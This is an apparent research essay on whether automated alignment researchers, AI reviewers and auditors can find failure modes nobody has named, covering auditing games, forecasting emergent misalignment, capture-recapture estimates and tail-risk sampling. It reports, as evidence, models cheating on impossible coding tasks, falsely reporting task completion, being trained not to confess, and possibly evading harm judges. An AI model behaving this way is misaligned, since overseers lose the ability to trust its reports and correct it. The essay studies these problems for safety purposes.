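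A preset list of concerns could also narrow the search. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri as a tool for testing hypotheses that researchers specify, and the standard scenarios in this experiment mostly gave the model chances to commit serious sabotage. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors who didn't. In half of those runs, their questions followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors without the summaries almost never raised. Auditors with the summaries found more cases of a model giving in to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17). But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for auditors who could only talk to the model.

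### Somebody had already thought of every planted flaw

A planted flaw is never an unnamed failure mode, because whoever plants it must describe it clearly enough to train a model and grade the auditor's guesses. The flaw could still be one that a particular auditor's training never anticipated, but none of these experiments appears to have selected flaws that were missing from the auditor's training data. A few of the 14 behaviours, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, are odd enough to be missing from most lists of AI risks, but many are standard worries.

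The games are also easier than a real audit because the auditor knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually throughout training. But the models were specifically trained not to confess, and a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. A low score in these games suggests that an auditor would struggle to find unnamed failure modes, but even a perfect score would not show that it could find them.

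Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that "we may not know what dangerous failures look like ahead of time". It proposes looking for cases where a model's internal processing is unusual, without specifying the fault in advance. A detector of this kind could have flagged the fish-recipe model only if somebody had happened to give the model a prompt about the sea.

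### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

An AAR might not need luck if it could predict which experiments would have surprising results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler skill, predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 past comparisons and able to search earlier papers was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer comparisons.

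The system and 25 human experts judged 45 pairs of ideas about language models, including some about alignment. The system chose correctly on 64.4 percent (29 pairs) and the experts, voting in groups of five, on 48.9 percent (22 pairs). The sample is too small to show how large the system's advantage is. But the result suggests that experts are poor at this task, which makes their failure to foresee emergent misalignment less surprising.

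Newer models do better without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five of them could predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. The study had no human forecasters for comparison. Half of the changes came from models instructed to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess.

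All five models underestimated the largest changes. Where the true change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. An uncertain forecaster should predict less extreme changes than the largest that occur, though Bansal and colleagues treat the underestimates as a systematic error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that explained as much of the variation as Opus 5.5 did would have predicted only about 1, so better calibration would not have made the biggest surprises look more likely in advance.

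Models' unreliable predictions would be less of a problem if the models were less confident in them. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered between 14 and 26 percent of the 405 questions correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts were right 80 percent of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5 percent on those they considered unpredictable. The models' confidence was about the same whether their answers were right or wrong.

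*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test. It contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure mode clearly more common. On a set where the true answer was "yes" half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent. Both models came out in 2026, so their training text probably discusses emergent misalignment, but they still could not predict when it would occur. This test did not include a human comparison either.

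Chen, Lee and colleagues built a system that did better, with 69.7 percent. One model reads the data and rates how strongly it pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model being trained already is to it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect can be predicted from how the original model represents the training data, but its method also uses misalignment scores from models that are already misaligned. Both methods came after researchers had discovered the effect by accident, and both learn from examples of it.

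Every question in *Alignment Forecasting* also names the failure to look for. For future work, the study suggests asking instead whether a dataset would cause any misalignment at all, and testing this by leaving some failure modes out of the system's training.

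## How review and training rewards can discard unfamiliar hypotheses and hide errors

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) can think of a failure mode that no one has named, but the idea may still be discarded. The AAR will usually propose more hypotheses than it can test, so it must rank them. Another model or a person may then score the ones it selects, and a laboratory may train the next agent on those scores. Each step can eliminate a good hypothesis because it looks strange or let through a mistake that looks right.

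### How models rank ideas

In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to judge the novelty of machine-learning ideas that experts had rated from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Five of the six never identified an idea in the top category, and Gemini 3 Pro rarely did. The models mostly gave middling scores. Yet their written reasons contained 61 to 70 percent of the experts' points about novelty, so they often noticed what was new about an idea but still rated it as ordinary. An AAR that ranked its own ideas this way would have no reason to test the most original one first.

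Model judges can also reward ideas that only sound original. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a model write 200 research ideas, then checked how closely they matched papers published over the following 30 months and how successful those papers were. Among the 100 ideas that the model wrote with access to earlier papers, those that another model had rated more novel tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.29). The other 100 showed no clear relationship. One vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework for alignment scored 8 out of 10 but matched none of the later papers.

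However, Jiang's measure gives zero to any idea that nobody published in time, so a hypothesis nobody else had conceived of would also score zero. The result shows that the judge was bad at predicting what researchers would do next, but it doesn't show that the unmatched ideas were bad.

Model judges also disagree with experts about overall quality. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 model judges matched experts' preferences between research proposals 60 to 73 percent of the time, consistent with the weak agreement Bao and colleagues found. Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. The three judges in *Re-Search* (2026) scored models from their own family only 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, while one judge's scores were about 1.2 points higher for all models.

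An unfamiliar idea can also disappear without anyone rejecting it. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) put 40 ideas through an automated process that repeatedly refined each idea, ran small experiments and wrote a report. Some ideas that began in other areas drifted towards interpretability, the already popular study of what happens inside a model. Ideas from the study's own method, which looks for directions that researchers are unlikely to think of, did not drift. The test was small, with only ten ideas per method.

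### How human reviewers treat unusual proposals

Stanford's case that grant review makes science conservative relied mostly on indirect figures. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested the idea more directly in a real grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for hypotheses about endocrine disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

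Boudreau and colleagues tried to separate novelty from quality using the 689 scores that came with detailed information about the proposal's author. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with other factors held constant. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and a little extra novelty raised the score among the more conventional proposals. The researchers could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty, so they could not rule out that the most novel proposals were weaker.

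Journals, by contrast, seem to favor novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The acceptance rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. The average rate was 32 percent.

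One likely reason for the difference is that a finished paper contains results that can persuade a sceptical reviewer, while reviewers have to judge a proposal on how plausible it sounds. This is encouraging for AARs, which can often run a cheap experiment before they ask for approval. It is less encouraging for failure modes that need a long or expensive test, because the agent then needs approval before it has any results.

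Reviewers may also object to risk more than to novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 grant periods funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Grants that produced the most disruptive work, meaning work that challenged earlier research instead of consolidating it, had a renewal rate about a quarter lower than those that produced the least disruptive work. But grants that produced novel work were more likely to be renewed. All these grants had already won funding, so the data exclude ideas that reviewers rejected at the start.

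A laboratory can also discard unfamiliar hypotheses by averaging reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that simply average the scores are less likely to fund them. If five reviewers give one idea 10, 9, 3, 2 and 2, its average is 5.2, and it ranks below an idea that all five rated 6. Letting reviewers see one another's scores could make this worse. In an experiment described in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones.

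Boudreau and Teplitskiy both measured novelty by unusual combinations of existing topics or sources, which corresponds to the least demanding grade of unanticipated hypothesis. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a claim that needs a concept the reviewers don't have. Darwin's difficulty with Galton's essay suggests that reviewers might misread such a claim.

### What AI reviewers reward and what they miss

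AI reviewers seem to mark down disruptive work as well. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared review scores from nine freely downloadable models with what happened to the papers after publication. The correlation between score and disruptiveness was −0.21 for the model with the strongest effect and −0.09 for human reviewers. The models also tended to prefer conventional papers, while people slightly preferred unconventional ones. All these correlations are weak. The papers were old enough to have five years of citations, so the models may have read about some of them in training.

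Models are better at separating acceptable from unacceptable work than at recognising the best work. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated the papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the models did.

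AI reviewers can also let errors through. In Akella and colleagues' study, the models gave full papers average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, and their scores differed most from human scores on the papers that people rated lowest. Clear scoring instructions and more time to reason together cut the average error of two models by 34 and 40 percent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors and described figures they had not been given.

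Stronger models with access to a paper's data and code do much better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised.

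However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with only 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers were models from three different companies, so shared weights cannot explain this. Similar training text may be one cause. Another may be that they all had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms each, which could have led them to the same obvious points. Either way, a second AI reviewer added less than a second person would have.

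### What training on approval does

If a laboratory trains agents on reviewers' scores, a small bias in the scores can have a large effect on what the agents propose. One common method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If the training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose reviewers score unfamiliar hypotheses one point lower than ordinary ones, and β is 0.25. An unfamiliar hypothesis then becomes e⁴, or about 55, times rarer relative to the ordinary ones. An agent that used to produce it once in 10,000 samples would now produce it about once in 550,000.

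The agent could learn that strange proposals score badly without reviewers ever seeing that hypothesis, if they had marked down enough other strange proposals. Jiang warns that training idea generators on model judges' scores could also push them towards impressive but empty proposals, although *HindSight* did not include such training.

The same pressure affects errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. Equally careful reviewers will catch 18 of these and miss 82. The agent will seem to them to have improved greatly, because they catch 82 percent fewer errors, but the number of errors that reach the safety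 assessment will have fallen by only 18 percent.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give this optimisation pressure as one of five reasons to expect mistakes in automated alignment research to be harder to find than human mistakes. They are concerned with the overall safety assessment, which has to give a well-calibrated probability that the next agent is not scheming and also show that the risk is low.

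Researchers cannot safely test an advanced AI by giving it a chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of internal activity. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real system, a task that Bowkis and colleagues class as hard to supervise. An agent that learned this task from human ratings would also learn the flaws in human judgement, and human reviewers would struggle to notice them.

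Another reason is that agents may make alien mistakes, which a person would be unlikely to make and so would not think to look for. Agents' errors are also more likely to coincide because they share training. Agents can produce far more research than people can, so reviewers are under pressure to read quickly, and the assessment has to cover a larger and more tangled body of evidence. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

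The evidence for these forecasts is uneven. Kim and colleagues' overlap figures support the worry about correlated errors, at least among reviewers. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding has less support so far, since Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods much easier to check than to invent. Many current failures are also easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples.

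People still design most of the measures that agents optimize. Once agents design their own measures, a flaw in one will carry over into every later study that uses it.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. But they might all assume, for example, that the persona selection model is correct. In this theory, a language model behaves as it does because it has taken on one of the characters it learned from text.

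Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the new model has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. A safe model would always produce the favourable result that a paper reports, and a misaligned one would produce it half the time. If the ten papers are independent, a misaligned model has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of producing all ten results, so the probability of misalignment falls from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent.

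Now suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, even a misaligned model would produce all ten favourable results. The chance that a misaligned model produces them is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of misalignment is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9 percent. That is more than 90 times the figure for independent papers. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

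The damage comes from the papers sharing the same assumption. If each paper relied on a separate assumption with the same 10 percent chance of being false, ten papers would still reduce the probability of misalignment to about 0.25 percent.

All ten papers could easily rest on the assumption that the list of failure modes is complete. No paper would need to state it, and a reviewer who checked each paper carefully would find nothing wrong.

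Comparing papers in pairs will not always reveal a dependency. If you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing one of these three facts does not help you predict another, but knowing any two gives you the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking, every paper that had assumed models could not do this would fail at once. A laboratory could ask an agent to select a few key papers so that people had fewer to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection.

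### Why better training and oversight may not be enough

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on related tasks they can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests all miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent can predict their results perfectly without learning anything about that kind. Developers also cannot measure whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to grade the task they don't know how to grade.

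The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person may only have to decide one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a safety assessment is split into smaller questions, some will still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new model. They also argue that existing methods combine the answers as if they were steps in a deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

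### Where Carlsmith is more hopeful

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He proposes starting with research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and using it to make conceptual research safer to automate. Relativity required an enormous conceptual leap, but it does not count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy and long-range forecasting do count, and people often keep disagreeing about them.

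Automated experiments could show which oversight methods work. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then having physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the AI's help, using different oversight methods. Researchers could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems too hard to check. With enough automated labour, researchers could run many such experiments.

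Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual and that there may be no second chance if it is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend experiments on problems whose answers the agents have not seen.

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree about how much unchecked judgement experimental work involves. Carlsmith thinks that judging alignment experiments is about as hard as judging work in biology or physics, where people have a good record. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy automated researcher will not require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think that almost every alignment experiment depends on a conceptual judgement about what a substitute shows about a more capable model. If so, automating the experiments first would produce many results that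 depend on the same doubtful judgements.

Biology and physics are a good comparison for a claim such as "this training reduces sycophancy", which further experiments can disprove. The comparison is less apt for "we have tested for everything that matters", because a laboratory may deploy the model before anyone finds what the tests missed. Carlsmith himself classes identifying threats as conceptual work.

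But he also lists emergent misalignment as an example of experimental research, which supports his side because researchers found it by accident. Running many more experiments would make such accidents more likely, provided that agents still ask questions with no obvious purpose. An agent that had to justify each question to a reviewer beforehand might never have asked the one that led Betley to the discovery.

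## Estimating how many failure modes a search has missed

A laboratory with many agents has to decide when to stop searching for failure modes, and the overlap between the agents' findings may help it decide. If two agents search separately and keep finding the same failure modes, perhaps few remain. If their lists hardly overlap, there are probably many more. Biologists and software engineers have methods that use such overlaps to estimate how much a search has missed.

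### Counting what two searchers have in common

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake using capture-recapture, which involves catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and later catching some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

Suppose one agent finds 40 failure modes and another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first agent found two thirds of what the second one found. If it also found two thirds of all the failure modes that exist, its 40 finds imply a total of 60:

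first searcher's finds × second searcher's finds / finds in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the agents have found 50 different failure modes, so about 10 are missing. That estimate looks like progress on the catch-all hypothesis, because it gives a number for the failure modes nobody has listed.

The calculation assumes that the failure modes the second agent found are no easier for the first agent to find than any others. Suppose there are really 100 failure modes, and both agents are copies of one model that can find only 60 of them. The first finds 40 of those 60 and the second finds 30. If they search independently within the 60, they will have about 40 × 30 / 60 = 20 in common. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is again 60, but the agents have missed 50 failure modes instead of 10. Adding more copies would make the estimate of 60 look more certain.

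Communication between agents can also distort the estimate. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, could see one another's results. This lowers the estimate if agents converge on the same ideas, because their finds overlap more, and raises it if they avoid what others have already found.

Human software inspectors have the same two tendencies, which Chun (2006) calls collusion and specialisation in *Analysis of Software Quality via a Goal Programming Approach*. In one of his hypothetical cases, two inspectors each find 70 of a program's 100 errors. They have 60 in common, so together they have found 80. The standard formula estimates a total of about 82, which implies that they missed 2 errors when they actually missed 20. Chun's own method allows for correlation between the inspectors and estimates about 87, which is closer but still well below 100.

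The correlation is hard to know. In the example of the two agents, a correlation of zero implies that the agents missed 10 failure modes, 0.36 implies 50, and 0.49 implies 150. The three counts fit all three correlations equally well. Chun suggests estimating the correlation from past inspections, but for failure modes that would require an earlier search for which someone later learned the complete list of failure modes.

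### Tests on software with known defects

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. Each inspector read documents that described what a program should do and contained between 15 and 29 known defects. With two inspectors, the standard formula's median estimate was 45 percent too low, and those of two other formulas were 36 and 52 percent too low. With three inspectors, the same formulas were still 28 to 34 percent too low. Some alternatives were usually closer but occasionally gave huge overestimates, and Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

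These inspectors did not collaborate, so a likely cause of the errors is that some defects are harder to find than others. For example, there might be 50 easy defects that each inspector has an 80 percent chance of finding and 50 hard ones with a 20 percent chance. Each inspector would find about 50 defects, and about 34 of them, mostly easy ones, would be found by both. The formula would then give 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 defects, when there are actually 100. An estimate based on two independent AI models would probably also be too low, because both models would find well-documented failure modes most easily.

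Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the number of defects when its assumptions were not met. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommend the jackknife, a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The jackknife estimates the total from how many inspectors found each defect, so it cannot account for defects that no inspector is able to see.

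Engineers have also estimated how many defects testers miss by planting some and counting how many the testers find, an idea that Briand and colleagues trace to Harlan Mills in 1972. Auditing games for AI models could be used the same way. If auditors find 10 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, they seem to have found half of the real flaws too, which implies a total of 60. But later engineers argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If auditors find real flaws only half as often as planted ones, they have found a quarter of the real flaws, and the total is 120.

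### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

The Good-Turing estimate needs only a single set of observations. Suppose a team has sorted 200 reports of a model misbehaving into kinds, and 12 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next report is of a new kind is then roughly

kinds seen once / number of observations = 12 / 200 = 6 percent

This is because any of the 200 reports could have arrived last, and the last report would have been new only if no other was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of them. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing also had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians have used similar counts to estimate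 how many animal species they have not yet seen and how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

A sample of 200 reports is small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that, for a sample of this size, puts the estimate within 36 percentage points of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. The error is usually much smaller, but narrowing the guaranteed margin to 2 points would take about 64,000 reports.

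The guarantee also requires the next report to come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the 200 reports came from people chatting with the model, the 6 percent applies to similar chats. It could be far too low once the company deploys the model as an agent that manages computer systems, because the new situations may bring out different faults.

Even when the source stays the same, the estimate measures frequency, not severity. The 6 percent might consist of many trivial faults or include a catastrophic one. A fault that causes one in a million reports adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of seeing something new, even if it does more harm than all the others combined.

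The estimate also depends on people recognising each failure and classifying it correctly. A team that mistook an unfamiliar failure for a familiar one, as some auditors did in the *AuditBench* experiment, would count fewer kinds of failure seen only once, which would lower the estimate. No one would report a failure that looks like good behaviour.

### Uses on language models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined Good-Turing estimate to language models' knowledge. They repeatedly asked nine models to name mathematical theorems, then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers from each. A version of GPT-4o produced 702 theorems out of an estimated total of 1,189. Across the nine models, the observed theorems made up 19 to 84 percent of the estimated total.

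A laboratory could do the same with the failure modes that an AAR proposes, to learn whether more samples are worth paying for. But the result would cover only what that model would eventually produce in response to the same prompt. Checking the answers would also be a problem. Li and colleagues accepted a theorem only if they could match it to an entry in Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sources, so they would have rejected a correct theorem that nobody had published. A similar check on failure modes would reject any that nobody had already named.

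The estimate can also be too low on data from language models. *Forking* (2026) used it to predict how often text continues a familiar passage in a way absent from the training data. The predictions closely followed the pattern of new continuations but underestimated their number.

A team could instead track how quickly its list of failure modes grows. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that, within one area of use, the number of recurring failure modes people have named grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures they have observed. If growth were exactly logarithmic, the list would double in length as observed failures rose from a thousand to a million, and it would never be complete. According to the paper, the growth curve still needs to be measured. Even if the list stopped growing, the searchers might only have run out of ideas.

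Nobody seems to have tested capture-recapture on language models' failure modes, and "coverage" in red teaming can mean something much weaker. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six predefined threat categories its system triggered, so even a perfect score would give no information about failures outside those categories.

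### Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Tests can also miss a known failure if it is rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

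To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model gives it 1 time in 10. In 1,000 samples, the altered model gives it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as only 1/1,000, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer. The total is 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 samples recovers the original rate of 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

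Researchers must define the behaviour before they start. They need examples of safe and unsafe behaviour to work out how to alter the model, and a judge, usually another model, to classify answers as harmful or harmless. If the judge cannot detect a failure, it classifies every answer that shows it as harmless, so the estimated probability is zero however common the failure is. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

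The probability can also change greatly with the wording of a request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance when the same request was reworded. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risks on requests they had held back, but these were rewordings from the same pool of 309 requests, so the test doesn't show that they could predict risks on a new kind of request.

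In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's internal activity. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for answers that consume excessive computing resources, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They too had to choose a measure of severity beforehand. Their probabilities apply to prompts they generated with another model, and real users' prompts may differ.

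Even when a harm is well defined, a test that finds no instance of it may be weak evidence that the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 458 clean results to make a harm rate of 1 percent ten times less probable relative to a rate of 0.5 percent. By the same formula, it takes about 4.6 million to do this for a rate of one in a million relative to a rate half as high. Kaur finds that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

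A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. In Kaur's example, a procedure brings out harm 90 percent of the time if a model is unsafe and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. One run that brings out no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. But to design such a procedure, people need to know which harm they are trying to bring out.

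### Using an estimate that is probably too low

Capture-recapture estimates are too low when searchers share blind spots or when some failure modes are harder to find than others, so the result is usually best read as a lower bound. If two copies of the same model produce lists of failure modes that overlap so little that the formula implies both missed 30, the true number is probably higher.

The estimate may instead be too high if a laboratory assigns agents to different areas, because they will have fewer finds in common. Mistaken finds also raise it. Suppose each of the two agents in the first example also lists 10 different failures that do not exist, with none on both lists. The estimate rises from 60 to 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. If the agents use different names for the same failure, the overlap is undercounted and the estimate rises again. A team therefore has to confirm each failure and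 merge duplicates before it can treat the result as a lower bound.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) points out that a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. It cites a review which found that inspections catch 57 percent of defects on average, and its example is a hypothetical company that uses this figure as its minimum standard. The company's inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects but estimate that there are only 24, so they think they have found 83 percent when they have found 67 percent. Both figures are above 57 percent, so the company is right to pass the document.

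With a standard of 80 percent, however, the company would use the same estimate to pass a document that should have failed. A safety team would probably want a high standard, and underestimating the total number of failure modes makes the search look more complete than it is. If the estimated share found is below the standard, the team has good reason to keep searching, but meeting the standard is not a good reason to stop. The two copies that could see only 60 of 100 failure modes would also meet the 80 percent standard, because they would appear to have found 83 percent of the failure modes when they had found half.

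## Oversight arrangements that could compensate

A laboratory can know that its list is probably missing 30 failure modes without knowing what they are. It can look for them by changing who searches and how, and it can test how good its searchers are. The searchers will still miss some, so the laboratory also has to release models in a way that limits the damage from failures nobody listed.

### Searchers from different model lineages

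Agents in one model lineage share weights, training data or training methods, so a laboratory could add agents from another lineage in the hope that they have different blind spots. Suppose each of two lineages cannot think of 40 percent of failure modes. If their blind spots are unrelated, 16 percent of failure modes escape both. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 28 percent, and with identical blind spots it is 40 percent.

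Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for failure modes, but there is good evidence about wrong answers to exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Using a model from another company therefore does not guarantee different mistakes.

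*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that agents built on different architectures are far less likely to make correlated errors. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, especially among models trained to follow instructions. It also found that using a different architecture may not add enough variety.

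A laboratory could measure how different two models are instead of assuming it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If the program can shorten two models' answers much more together than separately, the answers share patterns. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, correcting for which characters each model tends to use, and then checked how often the same models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On an index where zero is the level expected by chance, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure.

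Even the most dissimilar pairs of models failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether a team of dissimilar models gets better results.

A laboratory searching for failure modes should keep every lineage's suggestions, including those that only one model makes, rather than take a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. But somebody still has to recognise the right suggestion. If fifteen people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time, but their guesses would help only someone who could tell which answer was correct.

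Another model may be a poor judge for this purpose. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading other models marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which all four GPT and Claude models got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and warns against treating agreement between model families as evidence of correctness.

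The main difficulty with mixing lineages is access. A laboratory would have to let a competitor's model study an unreleased system, or use a weaker model that it can run itself.

### People who write before they read

People can also widen the search if they write down their own hypotheses before they see the agents' list. Someone who reads the list first may interpret a half-formed idea in its terms.

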